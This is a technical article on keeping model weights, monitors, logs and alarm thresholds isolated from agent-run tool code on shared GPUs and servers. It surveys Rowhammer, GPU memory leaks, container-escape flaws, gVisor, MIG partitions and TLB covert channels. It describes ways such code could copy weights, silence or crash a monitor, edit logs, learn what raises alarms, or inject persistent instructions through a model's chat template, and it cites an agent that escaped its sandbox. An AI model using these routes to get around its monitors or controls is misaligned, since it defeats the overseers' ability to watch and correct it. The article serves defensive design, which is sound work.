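# Isolating model weights and oversight state from untrusted programs on shared hardware

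## What an untrusted program shares with the model and its monitor

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command or a short program, other software runs it, and the result goes back to the model as text. The computer that runs this code often also holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It may also hold the oversight state, meaning the logs, monitor weights and code, alarm thresholds and shutdown settings that overseers rely on. Isolation means the boundaries that keep one program from reading or changing another program's memory. Most of these boundaries assume that memory chips keep what software stores in them. In 2014 researchers showed that an ordinary program could break that assumption, and since 2025 they have shown the same for GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. Deliberately causing a hardware error to get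 past a protection is called fault injection.

Code that an agent starts counts as untrusted even if nobody suspects the model. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining such code on Linux, describes agents running package scripts, downloaded files, tool outputs and commands that the model has just generated, with dozens of program launches a minute in a single task. Any of these may carry an attacker's instructions. *SideKernel* (2026), a sandbox for coding agents on macOS, assumes that the agent itself is an adversary with full control inside the sandbox, whether because of a malicious web page or the model's own error. This assumption is useful for judging a boundary because it doesn't require guessing what a model intends. *SideKernel* cites an OpenAI agent system that escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

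### One server and what sits where

The example in this section is a single machine with a CPU, host memory, a disk and one GPU. An inference server loads the model's weights into GPU memory, runs the model and answers requests. A harness, the loop that sends text to the model and carries out the tool calls in its replies, keeps the transcript. Tool code runs in a sandbox. A monitor, here a smaller model on the same GPU, reads the transcript and writes its verdicts to a log. Page tables translate each program's addresses into physical memory locations and so determine what memory the program can reach.

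| Item | Disk | Host memory | GPU memory | On-chip cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | file | during loading | as long as the model runs | parts in use |
| Transcript | saved copy | the harness's copy | the model's working values | parts in use |
| Monitor | program and weight files | program, thresholds | its weights and working values | parts in use |
| Log | file | entries not yet on disk | none | recent entries |
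| Tool code | sandbox files | its own data | only if it may use the GPU | whatever it last touched |
| Page tables | none | the CPU's | the GPU's | recent translations |

Permissions keep these items apart, but the same components serve all of them. Every program on the machine uses the same host memory chips and disk, and usually the same outer CPU cache. On the GPU, each compute unit has its own small cache, and all units share a second-level cache (Hu, Brown and colleagues, *GDDRHammer*).

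According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company's hosted agent service first ran the harness, the session log and the sandbox in a single container, so generated code ran next to the credentials. Anthropic then moved the harness and the log out and made the credentials unreachable from the sandbox. The log records every model call, tool call and result, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*. The redesign separates the programs and defines the interfaces between them, but does not specify which of them run on the same physical machine. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of published coding agents, found one agent that runs commands as ordinary processes without a container and several that use Docker containers. One of the Docker-based agents, OpenHands, keeps its controller on the host and communicates with a small server inside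 the container.

### Four places to run the tool code

Many agents only edit files and run tests, and their tool code needs no GPU. This code shares the CPU, host memory and disk with the harness, the monitor's program and the log, but has no direct access to GPU memory. If the sandbox is a container, the code also shares the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single kernel vulnerability is enough to let code escape. For generated code, it suggests gVisor, which puts a second, unprivileged kernel between the code and the host's kernel, or Kata Containers, which run each workload in a light virtual machine with its own kernel. With either one, the tool code's data is still stored in the same memory chips as the machine's other data.

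The tool code can run on a second GPU in the same machine that holds none of the agent's weights. Both GPUs still depend on one driver, the privileged host program that manages them, and both exchange data with host memory, which holds the monitor's program and the log.

Sharing one GPU saves the cost of a second card and brings the tool code closest to the weights. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, describe two ways of doing it on cards from NVIDIA, the main maker of GPUs for AI: programs take turns, or they run side by side through the company's Multi-Process Service. The weights of the agent's model, the monitor's weights and the tool code's data then lie in the same memory chips. (Multi-Instance GPU, which NVIDIA offers on some cards, divides the compute units and the memory into partitions.)

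When the tool code runs on a separate machine, it shares only a network connection with the server. Operators can also leave the tool code on the server and move the logs and the monitor to another machine.

Designers tend to accept weaker isolation when an untrusted program needs a GPU. The sandbox in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) uses a virtual machine for full isolation, but falls back on containers when the user and the agent both need the GPU. That may be a reasonable tradeoff under the paper's threat model, which covers one developer on one machine, but an escape from the sandbox would do more harm on a server that holds valuable weights.

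In all four arrangements, the agent's model uses its own weights to compute every word it produces, but the code it starts is a separate program. In the design Anthropic describes, the harness sends the sandbox a tool name and an input, and gets back a string of text. The sandbox doesn't need to hold any weights or log entries for this exchange. Tool code that trains or tests a model does have to load weights, but not necessarily those of the model that requested the job.

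Agent-accessible memory is all memory that code started by an agent can read or write, whether by permission or through a fault. The aim is to keep the weights of the agent's model and all oversight state out of this memory. A designer can check permissions by reading a configuration, but faults are much harder to rule out.

### Reading, altering, stopping

Reading a model's weights amounts to copying the model, and anyone with a copy can run it outside all the developer's controls. In the GPUBreach experiments, Lin and colleagues read a language model's weights from GPU memory while an inference server was using them. Defenses against reading include page tables and clearing memory before another program receives it. Confidential computing, which runs a workload in a hardware-protected environment, aims to prevent even the machine's owner from reading the data.

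An attacker can do damage by altering weights or a monitor without copying either. Changing a threshold can silence an alarm, and changing a log can mislead later investigators. Checksums reveal changed weights if someone compares them. Error-correcting codes (ECC) use extra stored bits to detect or repair some errors as hardware reads data from memory. Neither method catches every change. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues changed one branch instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's matrix library in GPU memory. They left the weights alone, so a checksum over the weights would still have matched. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running times stayed within 7% of normal. A monitor model that calls the same library would presumably degrade too, although a monitor that outputs nonsense is easier to notice than one that passes everything.

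Stopping the monitor takes the least precision. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, caused memory errors that a GPU's ECC could detect but not repair. On NVIDIA's Ampere cards, the generation they studied, such an error aborts every program on the GPU and leaves the card unusable until it is reset, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. ECC helps by turning corruption that would have gone unreported into a visible crash, but if the monitor is on that card, the crash stops it. An agent whose model runs on the same card stops too, but one whose model runs elsewhere continues unmonitored unless the harness requires a fresh verdict before proceeding. Checksums and confidential computing do not help here, but running the monitor on a separate machine does, together with a rule that the agent halts when the monitor stops responding.

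### One memory access, from program to chip

Suppose the tool code reads one number from host memory. Its instruction contains a virtual address, which has meaning only inside that program. The CPU's memory management unit looks for a recent translation of the address. If it finds none, it walks the page tables, fetching their entries from the cache or from DRAM, the chips that make up main memory. The kernel writes these tables. If they contain no entry for the address, or an entry that forbids the access, the read fails. A program therefore cannot address memory that the kernel has not mapped for it. A valid entry gives a physical address. If no cache holds the data, the memory controller converts that address into a DRAM location, specified by a channel, a bank within it, and a row within the bank.

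A program on the GPU gets memory in a similar way. It asks NVIDIA's software for memory, and the driver, which runs with kernel privileges on the host, picks the physical pages and writes the GPU's page tables. The GPU's own memory management unit uses these tables to translate each address and keep the programs' address spaces separate. Every process has its own tables, and Lin and colleagues explain in *GPUBreach* that all of them are stored in GPU memory. Most of the bits in a table entry give the location of a page. Others mark the page as read-only or privileged, and two bits record whether it is in GPU memory or the host's. After translation, the request goes through the caches and, if they don't hold the data, to a memory controller on the GPU and then to memory. The workstation cards in these experiments use GDDR6, a version of GDDR. Most data-center accelerators (processors built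 for the arithmetic of AI models) use HBM, the other main kind of GPU memory.

An entry that points to host memory involves another path, direct memory access (DMA), which lets GPUs, network cards and disks read and write that memory without going through the CPU. In *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, the Linux manual for driver writers, Miller, Henderson and Jelinek describe three addresses for one buffer. The driver receives a virtual address, X, which the CPU's page tables map to a physical address, Y. The device cannot use X, because DMA does not go through those tables. In some simple systems, the device uses Y directly. In many others, it uses a third address, Z, which an IOMMU translates to Y. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of host memory a device may reach. The guide tells drivers to keep such a mapping only as long as the transfer needs it.

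The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page, on giving programs direct access to devices, calls DMA by far the most critical aspect of security in such a system. It also explains that the IOMMU can't always isolate each device individually. Parts of one multi-function card may exchange data without passing through the IOMMU, and some bridges make all the devices behind them look like one. Linux therefore assigns devices in groups. Anyone who relies on a second GPU for isolation should check whether the two cards are in different groups.

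Even a well-configured IOMMU must let a GPU access the buffers it uses to exchange messages with its driver, because the GPU cannot work without them. The IOMMU limits where in host memory the GPU can write, but not what it writes there, so the driver has to check that the contents are safe to use. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places in NVIDIA's driver that used values from GPU-managed structures without checking them.

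### How a memory chip loses a bit

A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, with a transistor as its switch. A wire called the wordline opens all the switches in a row at once, and a wire called the bitline runs along each column. To read a cell, the chip activates its whole row, and each capacitor in the row shares its charge with its bitline. This changes the bitline's voltage by only some tens of millivolts, according to *Quantifying Memory Cells Vulnerability for DRAM Security* (2026). The chip amplifies these signals and holds the result in a row buffer, where reads and writes take place until the controller closes the row and opens another.

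A memory cell's capacitor leaks charge, so the cell eventually loses its bit if left alone. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) explains that the memory controller therefore restores the charge of every row on a schedule. In GDDR6, the controller sends a refresh command about every 1.9 microseconds. Each command refreshes some of the rows, and roughly 17,000 commands cover the whole memory in 32 milliseconds.

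The refresh schedule works as long as cells leak at their normal rate, but Rowhammer makes some of them leak faster. Activating a row switches its wordline on and off, and each time this happens, vulnerable cells in nearby rows lose a little extra charge. If a program activates one row often enough before its neighbour's next refresh, a bit in that neighbour can change. Researchers call the activated row the aggressor and its neighbour the victim.

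*RowHammer*, a retrospective by two of the discoverers (Mutlu and Kim, 2019), gives three likely causes of these errors. A changing voltage on one wordline can partly switch on the transistors of the next row. Unintended conductive bridges between cells can carry charge away. Long use can also drive energetic charge carriers into neighbouring rows, where they change the stored charge or make the transistors leakier. At least two major manufacturers confirmed all three as potential causes. In the original tests, on chips refreshed every 64 milliseconds, 110 of 129 memory modules showed these errors, including every module made in 2012 and 2013. Shrinking cells have since made the problem worse. In published figures collected by Hu and colleagues, the first bits changed after about 139,000 activations in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power variety.

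Rowhammer is a security problem as well as a reliability problem, partly because a program can cause the errors just by reading memory. A read should not change any data, and a write should change data only at its own address. Mutlu and Kim point out that Rowhammer violates both rules. The errors are also repeatable. A cell that has flipped once is very likely to flip again under the same pattern of accesses, so an attacker can plan around it.

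Memory makers responded with target row refresh (TRR), a defence inside the chip that samples or counts activations, identifies heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours before they lose enough charge to flip bits. According to Hu and colleagues, a counter-based version tracks about 16 rows per bank. A bank has thousands, so a program that repeatedly activates many rows can leave some aggressor rows untracked. Manufacturers had claimed that their new DDR4 chips were free of Rowhammer. Mutlu (2023) recalls in *Retrospective* that the TRRespass experiments refuted this claim in 2020, and he judged that nobody had yet found an efficient and completely secure solution. GDDR6 chips contain a mechanism similar to TRR.

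*ScaleDisturb* (2026) describes two additions to the DDR5 standard that address the tracking problem. Refresh management is a command that gives the chip extra time, 195 nanoseconds in one example, to refresh likely victim rows. Per-row activation counting gives every row its own counter, so no row goes untracked. However, recent work that Hu and colleagues cite found that the memory controllers of CPUs with DDR5 don't use refresh management. The discoverers of the problem proposed refreshing a neighbouring row with a small probability, such as 0.001, whenever a row closes, which requires no counters. On the chips of 2014, this reduced performance by less than 0.75%.

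### Addresses and neighbours

Page tables control which addresses a program can access, but Rowhammer damages memory physically next to the memory being accessed. Tool code can read only its own pages and still damage the next row, which may belong to the kernel, the monitor or the inference server. Because the tool code never issues an address in that row, the memory management unit has no access to block. *PThammer* (2020) states that Rowhammer gets past the isolation between processes, and between user programs and the kernel, even when the software has no vulnerability.

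Software also has trouble telling which rows are neighbours. On an RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card, Hu and colleagues searched for the rows that could disturb six weak cells. Counting by address, the true neighbours were one to seven rows away. An operator who uses addresses to leave a one-row gap between two programs therefore cannot be sure that a row separates them on the chip.

The more serious problem is that the page tables are also stored in DRAM. If a bit changes in the part of an entry that gives a page's location, the entry points to a page that the kernel or driver never granted. The memory management unit then enforces the corrupted table as it would a correct one.

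*An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) sorts preventive measures into refreshing victim rows, slowing down access to aggressor rows, and physically isolating the two from each other. Isolation can be achieved, for example, by placing page tables where ordinary programs cannot access any adjacent row. *PThammer* describes a way around this defense. The processor fetches page-table entries on a program's behalf, and a program that can trigger enough of these fetches can hammer rows it has no access to itself. Lin and colleagues consider this possible in theory on GPUs, but harder there because GPU memory responds more slowly.

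On the example server, much depends on which data can lie next to the tool code's data in memory. If the tool code has no GPU, the neighbouring data in host memory may include the monitor's program and thresholds, log entries on their way to disk, and the CPU's page tables, but the weights in GPU memory are out of direct range. If it runs on a second GPU, that card's page tables are within range, and the card has a DMA path to the host. If it runs on the same GPU as the models, both models' weights may lie next to its data.

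A separate machine shares no memory chips with the model, but Mutlu and Kim list an attack that caused Rowhammer errors in a remote system through remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one computer read and write another's memory over a network. Large AI clusters commonly use RDMA, so an operator who moves the sandbox to another machine should make sure that the link between the two machines does not allow RDMA.

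## Containers, time-sharing and memory that is not cleared

Several well-documented failures of GPU isolation came from mistakes in how a GPU passes from one program to the next, or in the software that prepares a container to use a GPU, and involved no hardware fault. Vendors could fix most of them with an update, which is not true of Rowhammer, but an attacker will not bother to induce hardware faults while an easier route is open.

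### Taking turns and running side by side

A program uses a GPU by sending it many short routines called kernels, each of which does one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. (These are unrelated to the kernel of an operating system.) Under time-slicing, an NVIDIA card runs one program's kernels at a time and switches between programs. A waiting program's data usually stays in GPU memory, where the page tables protect it.

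NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets routines from several programs run on the card at the same time. Lin and colleagues give a workstation as the typical place for time-slicing, and containers belonging to different users as a typical use of MPS. The two differ in how they handle errors. *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design document for adding GPU support to the gVisor sandbox, cites NVIDIA's guide to show that MPS provides "memory protection" but not "error isolation". gVisor's developers therefore doubted that sandboxed containers could safely use MPS, and considered denying them access. On the example server, tool code running beside the monitor under MPS might bring the monitor down by crashing, without touching the monitor's memory.

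### What a container separates

A container is a set of ordinary processes that can see only part of the host machine. The host's kernel uses namespaces to give them their own files, process list and network, and cgroups to limit how much processor time and memory they can use. All containers on the host share this kernel.

A GPU adds a second shared component, the driver. Programs in a container send it control requests through a few device files, while most of the data moves through memory that the driver has mapped for the program. The driver stops one program's connection from using objects that another connection created. The same driver checks and page tables that separate any two processes therefore separate two containers on one GPU, and the container itself adds no protection on the GPU.

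NVIDIA's driver is a large body of privileged code. In 2023 gVisor's developers observed that NVIDIA published driver vulnerabilities in fairly large batches every three to four months, with too little detail for outsiders to tell how many a filter could block.

### LeftoverLocals

Besides its main memory, a GPU has a small, fast store called local memory in each compute unit, typically 16 to 64 KB. Routines copy values they will need repeatedly into this store. If nothing clears it when a routine ends, the next routine can read what the last one left, even if the two belong to different programs.

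Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, demonstrated this on Apple, Qualcomm and AMD GPUs, across both process and container boundaries. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a longer account from the security company they worked for, describes the test. One program filled local memory with a known value. A second program read local memory without first writing to it, and looked for that value. The researchers tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on devices from those three. The NVIDIA, Intel and Imagination devices returned only zeros, although Google later saw the leak on other Imagination GPUs. Some Arm devices returned data that was neither zero nor the known value, and Arm concluded that it didn't come from a leak.

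The researchers then eavesdropped on a conversation with a language model. The victim ran a model with 7 billion weights on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each. Every routine could leave about 5.5 MB behind in that memory, or roughly 181 MB per query across the model's approximately 33 layers.

That was enough to reconstruct the model's replies, but far too little to copy the model. The researchers could collect about 80 MB of weights across all layers, which they judged enough to recognise a publicly available model. The last step of producing a word multiplies a matrix of weights, about 128 MB here, by a vector of about 4 KB. Only the vector fit into local memory, so the researchers took it from the leak, took the matrix from the public copy of the model, and repeated the multiplication themselves. The recovered text had some repeated, missing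 and wrong words, but was easy to follow.

Two details limit the result. The researchers had replaced the matrix-vector routine in llama.cpp, the victim's software, with their own version, which kept the whole vector in local memory. They considered an attack on the original routine possible but more complicated. The method also needs a public copy of the weights. If the model had been private, the attacker would still have obtained fragments of weights and some intermediate values, but would have had no ready way to turn those values into words.

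Monitors may have been more exposed than private models, since monitors that are cheap to run are often open models. Tool code that shared a vulnerable GPU with such a monitor could in principle have read its verdicts, though not changed them, and learned which behaviour raises an alarm. The operator would have been unlikely to notice, because GPUs neither check nor log reads of uninitialized memory.

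The obvious fix is to clear local memory after each routine. The open-source Mesa drivers for AMD cards already did this, but in a separate routine, so another program's routine could run in between and read the data. According to Trail of Bits, the computation and the clearing have to happen as one step that nothing can interrupt. Developers can also write zeros at the end of their own GPU routines, but a compiler may remove these writes because no later instruction reads the zeros, and many of the routines are deep inside libraries that few people inspect.

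When Trail of Bits published the flaw in January 2024, the fixes were uneven:

| Vendor | Position in January 2024 |
|---|---|
| Apple | Fixes in the A17 and M3 processors; a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Firmware patch for some devices |
| AMD | Devices still affected; the company was looking into repairs |
| Imagination | Fix released to customers in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA, Arm | Both companies confirmed that their devices had no such leak |

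NVIDIA's cards may have shown no leak because earlier academic work had already found leaks between processes on them, including leaks through local memory. Trail of Bits also thought large cloud providers were unlikely to be vulnerable, because they rarely let customers share a GPU in this way, but it had no conclusive evidence.

Since then, research on NVIDIA cards has moved on to attacks that clearing memory cannot stop. Clearing protects only data that a program has finished with, and the weights that Lin and colleagues read with Rowhammer were still in use.

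### The helper that prepares a GPU container

A new container cannot access the GPU until a program places the driver's libraries and device files inside it. On most systems with NVIDIA cards, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit does this. It runs on the host with the host's privileges, and it works on a file system that came from the container image, the packaged files from which the container starts. Whoever built the image therefore supplies the input to a privileged program before many of the container's restrictions are in force.

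Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz noticed that AI hosting services often run different customers' containers on one GPU, and wanted to know whether the shared card would give access to other customers' models, prompts or datasets. They put the GPU work aside when they saw how much the NVIDIA Container Toolkit exposed, and in September 2024 they reported a vulnerability in it, CVE-2024-0132. The toolkit checked file paths inside the container but did not recheck them before using them. A malicious image could redirect a path between the check and the use, and so gain access to the host's whole file system. This access was read-only at first, but Wiz was able to use it to take full control of the host.

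NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 of the toolkit within the month, but its security team found a way around the fix. Wiz withheld the technical details until version 1.17.4 fixed both the original flaw and the bypass, CVE-2025-23359. Systems that attach GPUs through the newer Container Device Interface never ran the faulty code. Wiz found that the flaw was exploitable on several cloud providers. On some of them, an attacker could have taken over an entire cluster of machines shared by several customers.

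Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in a set-up step that the toolkit also runs on the host as a privileged process. This process inherited environment settings from the container image, so an attacker who built the image could make the process load code of their choosing, which then ran with full control of the host. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed it in July 2025, and operators who couldn't update at once could turn off the faulty step. Operators should check the version of the toolkit itself, because sources disagree about which version of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a cluster, contains the fix. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 as affected, while AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists it as the fix.

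On a shared machine, an attacker who controlled the host could have read, copied or altered the models and data of every other customer. Wiz does not report that anyone took a model through either flaw, but its researchers had already reached customer data at two hosting services, Replicate and DigitalOcean, through similar escapes.

For the example server, an escape of this kind is far worse than LeftoverLocals. An attacker with control of the host can copy the weights file from the disk, edit the log, change the monitor's thresholds or stop the monitor. To exploit either escape flaw, the attacker must control the container image. An agent has that control if it can build images, or download them and start them with GPU access, but not if it only runs commands inside a container that the operator has built. Operators can close off this route by fixing the image in advance and blocking the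 agent from running the commands that start containers.

### gVisor, and a GPU of one's own

Wiz concludes that containers should never be the only barrier between customers, and recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. The alternatives differ mainly in how much of the host's privileged code an untrusted program can still reach.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Virtual machine with a whole GPU |
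|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that answers the program's calls | the host's | gVisor's own, without host privileges | the virtual machine's |
| GPU driver | the host's | the host's, behind a filter | the virtual machine's |
| Can other programs use the same card? | yes | yes | no |
| Isolation still relies on | host kernel, driver, toolkit | gVisor, driver, toolkit | virtual machine software, IOMMU, GPU firmware |

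gVisor answers most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own calls to the host. It cannot treat the GPU this way, because it contains no GPU driver. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that it copies each control request and passes it on to NVIDIA's driver on the host, provided the request is on a list. The developers compiled the list by running many GPU programs and recording what they needed. If a vulnerability lies in a driver function that is not on the list, gVisor blocks the way to it. If the function is on the list, gVisor gives almost no protection.

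gVisor does not validate the buffers that the GPU uses for DMA, and it adds no hardware isolation to what the driver sets up. The 2023 design document lists extra separation between GPU workloads as a non-goal. gVisor would therefore not have protected against leftover data in local memory. It also still needs the Container Toolkit. Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 exposed the host's files to a gVisor sandbox too, although the last step to full control needed changes on some versions of Linux.

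gVisor's developers describe the slowdown as negligible but publish no measurement with the claim. It is plausible for programs that spend their time on the GPU, since their data moves through mapped memory and not through the requests that gVisor copies. It says less about typical tool code, which opens many files and starts many processes. There is also a cost in maintenance. NVIDIA changes the driver's interface between releases, so gVisor supports only selected driver versions and insists on an exact match. Its developers urge users to install driver updates promptly, because gVisor can't shield the driver, but an operator may first have to wait for a version of gVisor that supports the new driver.

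Passing a whole GPU through to a virtual machine removes the shared driver. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes an experimental version of this for sandboxes. Linux detaches the card from the host's driver and assigns it to the virtual machine through VFIO, the kernel's mechanism for direct device access. Software inside the virtual machine then operates the hardware directly. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the GPU driver gains control of a virtual machine they were already using. Google's cloud also passes GPUs through to virtual machines, according to gVisor's design document.

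The host still depends on the IOMMU to confine the card's DMA, and on the software that runs the virtual machine. The card's firmware also matters, because the guest has direct access to the device. Only one customer uses the card at a time, but clearing its memory becomes important again whenever the operator reassigns it. Otherwise, data from one virtual machine could leak to the next, the same kind of leak as LeftoverLocals.

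The main cost of passthrough is the card. Docker requires a GPU that nothing else is using, so a server that runs its model on one card needs a second for the tool code. That is a high price for a sandbox that needs a GPU a few minutes a day, and it explains why hosting services share cards at all. In return, the weights and the tool code's GPU data no longer occupy the same memory chips, which neither a container nor gVisor can offer. (NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU is meant as a cheaper middle way.)

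### Flaws in sandboxes built for agents

NVIDIA makes an open-source sandbox for agents called OpenShell. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to give a sandboxed agent GPU access* (2026), OpenShell exposes the GPU inside the agent's container, while the agent remains an unprivileged user who can open only files in declared locations. This design is closer to a well-restricted container than to a virtual machine with its own GPU.

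On August 25, 2026, NVIDIA published fixes for 18 vulnerabilities in OpenShell and in NemoClaw, a package that can run agents inside OpenShell with a model on the same machine. Several of them affect the isolation of agents. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists two in OpenShell with a severity of 9.9 out of 10. One, CVE-2026-65093, allowed an escape from the sandbox. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) lists versions up to 0.0.33 as affected and classifies the error as an uncontrolled search path, meaning that a program looks for files it needs in places an attacker can influence. The toolkit flaw of 2025 was similar. The other, CVE-2026-65083, was in the interface that creates sandboxes, which accepted some inputs it should have refused, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026). A less severe flaw let requests bypass OpenShell's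 network rules on Linux.

The NemoClaw case is more instructive for oversight because the researchers changed the model's behaviour without altering the agent's sandbox. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that NemoClaw set its local model server, Ollama, to accept connections from the network, and Ollama did not authenticate callers. Researchers at Oasis Security reached the server from a malicious web page and altered the model's chat template, which arranges messages into the text the model receives. The instructions they added still applied in later conversations, even when the agent supplied a different system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation).

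NVIDIA patched this flaw, CVE-2026-65105, on the same day. Its bulletin lists version 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed, so administrators have to check that their copy contains the corrected code. eSecurity Planet also recommends accepting connections only from the same machine unless wider access is needed, and requiring authentication for any remote access. On a server that runs untrusted tool code, limiting connections to the same machine may not be enough, because a sandbox that can send ordinary requests to the model server may also be able to reach its administrative functions.

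A checksum over the weights would miss a changed chat template, just as it would miss the altered matrix library. If the monitor runs on the same kind of server, its template is part of the oversight state, like its thresholds, and operators should regularly compare the template with a known good copy stored elsewhere.

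## Hardware partitions of one GPU: NVIDIA Multi-Instance GPU

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced in 2020 with the A100, splits one card into partitions, each with its own compute units and its own share of the second-level cache and memory. An operator who can't spare a second card for tool code can put the monitor in one partition and the tool code in another. Researchers have found two ways for a program in one partition to affect the timing of a program in another, though neither lets a program read the other partition's memory.

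### Slices of memory and compute

According to NVIDIA's *Concepts*, a chapter of the MIG manual, an A100 has eight memory slices and seven compute slices. A memory slice is about an eighth of the memory's capacity and bandwidth, together with the memory controllers and cache that serve it. A compute slice is about a seventh of the compute units. Administrators can combine slices only by choosing from a list of profiles, such as 3g.40gb, which has three compute slices and 40 GB of memory.

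NVIDIA (2025) claims in its user guide that each partition's compute units have "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system". According to the guide, each partition has its own cache banks, memory controllers, DRAM address buses and crossbar ports, which connect the compute units to the cache.

Under time-slicing, by contrast, the program whose turn it is uses all of this hardware. Page tables still separate the programs, so AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* overstates the difference when it describes time-slicing as sharing a GPU "without isolation". MIG is meant to add a second boundary in hardware. It also offers error isolation, which MPS lacks, so a crash in the tool code's partition should leave the monitor running.

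In some MIG configurations, several programs share the same memory. An administrator can divide a partition into "compute instances", which have separate compute units but share all of the partition's memory. Virtual machines can also take turns inside one partition, a mode that NVIDIA introduced with the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. BrainAI Pro's *NVIDIA vGPU 19.0 Enables Graphics and AI Virtualization on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2025), a summary of an NVIDIA post, gives a maximum of 48 virtual machines for that card. It has at most four partitions, so 12 virtual machines could share each one. A customer whose cloud provider uses MIG should ask whether anyone else shares their partition.

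Turning MIG on requires administrator rights on the host. By default, so does creating or removing partitions. The administrator can let other users do this by changing a file permission, but that would be unwise on a server that runs untrusted code. For virtual machines, the administrator of the hypervisor (the software that runs them) sets up the partitions, according to NVIDIA's *Host MIG Provisioning*.

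A reboot erases the partitions. NVIDIA's *Getting Started with MIG* explains that Ampere cards such as the A100 stay in MIG mode, and no program can compute on the GPU until someone recreates the partitions. Cards from the Hopper generation onward, including the H100, leave MIG mode and come back as one undivided GPU. If a start-up script then gives a sandbox access to "the GPU", the tool code can use the whole GPU. The script should recreate and check the partitions before it starts any container.

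NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* lists the A100, H100, H200 and B200 with up to seven partitions each, the A30 with up to four, and two Blackwell workstation cards, the RTX PRO 6000 with up to four and the RTX PRO 5000 with up to two. NVIDIA's product page adds the Rubin generation. *Supported GPUs* does not list the RTX A6000, on which Lin and colleagues ran their Rowhammer experiments.

### A monitor and tool code on one 80 GB card

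Suppose the server has an 80 GB H100. Using the sizes in NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles*, the operator could divide it like this:

| | Monitor (4g.40gb) | Tool code (3g.40gb) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 40 GB | 40 GB |
| Compute slices | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Second-level cache | half | half |
| GPU memory it can address | its own 40 GB | its own 40 GB |
| Host memory it can address | buffers the driver has mapped for it | buffers the driver has mapped for it |

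At two bytes per weight, a monitor with 8 billion weights needs 16 GB, which leaves room for the transcripts it reads. The agent's own model has to fit beside it or run on another card. At this precision, a model with more than 20 billion weights would not fit in a 40 GB partition even alone, so MIG is of little use to an operator whose model already fills the card. If the tool code needs less memory, a 1g.10gb partition is enough, and the operator can add a 2g.20gb partition for another model.

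The partition looks to the tool code like a complete, smaller GPU. Programs in different partitions cannot use CUDA's feature for sharing GPU memory between processes, and a card in MIG mode cannot exchange data directly with another GPU. GPUDirect RDMA still lets a network card read and write a partition's memory, so an operator should disable it for the sandbox unless the tool code needs it.

Both partitions depend on the same driver, which fully controls both. They also share the firmware on the card's management processor, the connection to the host, and the power supply and cooling. An attacker who takes over the host through a flaw like those in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit can read both partitions. If each partition is in its own virtual machine, they no longer share an operating system kernel. However, this setup still runs NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager on the host with high privileges,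 whereas passing a whole card through to a virtual machine does not.

### Address translation shared by all partitions

NVIDIA publishes almost nothing about the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), the part of a GPU that holds recent address translations. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether MIG divides the TLB.

A GPU doesn't automatically update its TLB when a page table changes, and the researchers used this to study the TLB. With administrator rights on their own machine, they let the GPU use a translation, edited its page table entry in GPU memory to point to a new page, and ran a chosen series of memory accesses. If the GPU then still reached the old page, the old translation was still in the TLB, and if it reached the new page, the accesses had pushed the old translation out. By varying the accesses, they worked out the size and layout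 of each TLB level.

On the A30 and A100, the researchers found three levels of TLB. Two neighbouring compute units share a small TLB, a larger group of units shares the next, and all units on the card share the last. The last level measured the same size inside a MIG partition as it had without MIG, although a partitioned TLB should have looked smaller. The researchers then tested two partitions together and confirmed that accesses in one could evict translations belonging to the other.

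A program cannot read another program's translations this way, but it can detect when its own have been removed from the TLB. An access took less than 850 clock cycles when the TLB held the translation and usually more than 1,250 when it didn't. The researchers used this difference to build a covert channel, which lets two programs communicate through a mechanism not designed for communication. The sender disturbed one part of the shared TLB to signal a 0 and another part to signal a 1, while the receiver timed its own accesses.

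| Test | Kilobits per second | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| A30 in the laboratory | 31.47 | 0.21% |
| A100 in a commercial cloud, other programs idle | 31.36 | 0.23% |
| Same, with a third customer training an image classifier | 31.30 | 0.22% |
| Same, with the sender's own partition training one | 25.42 | 0.47% |

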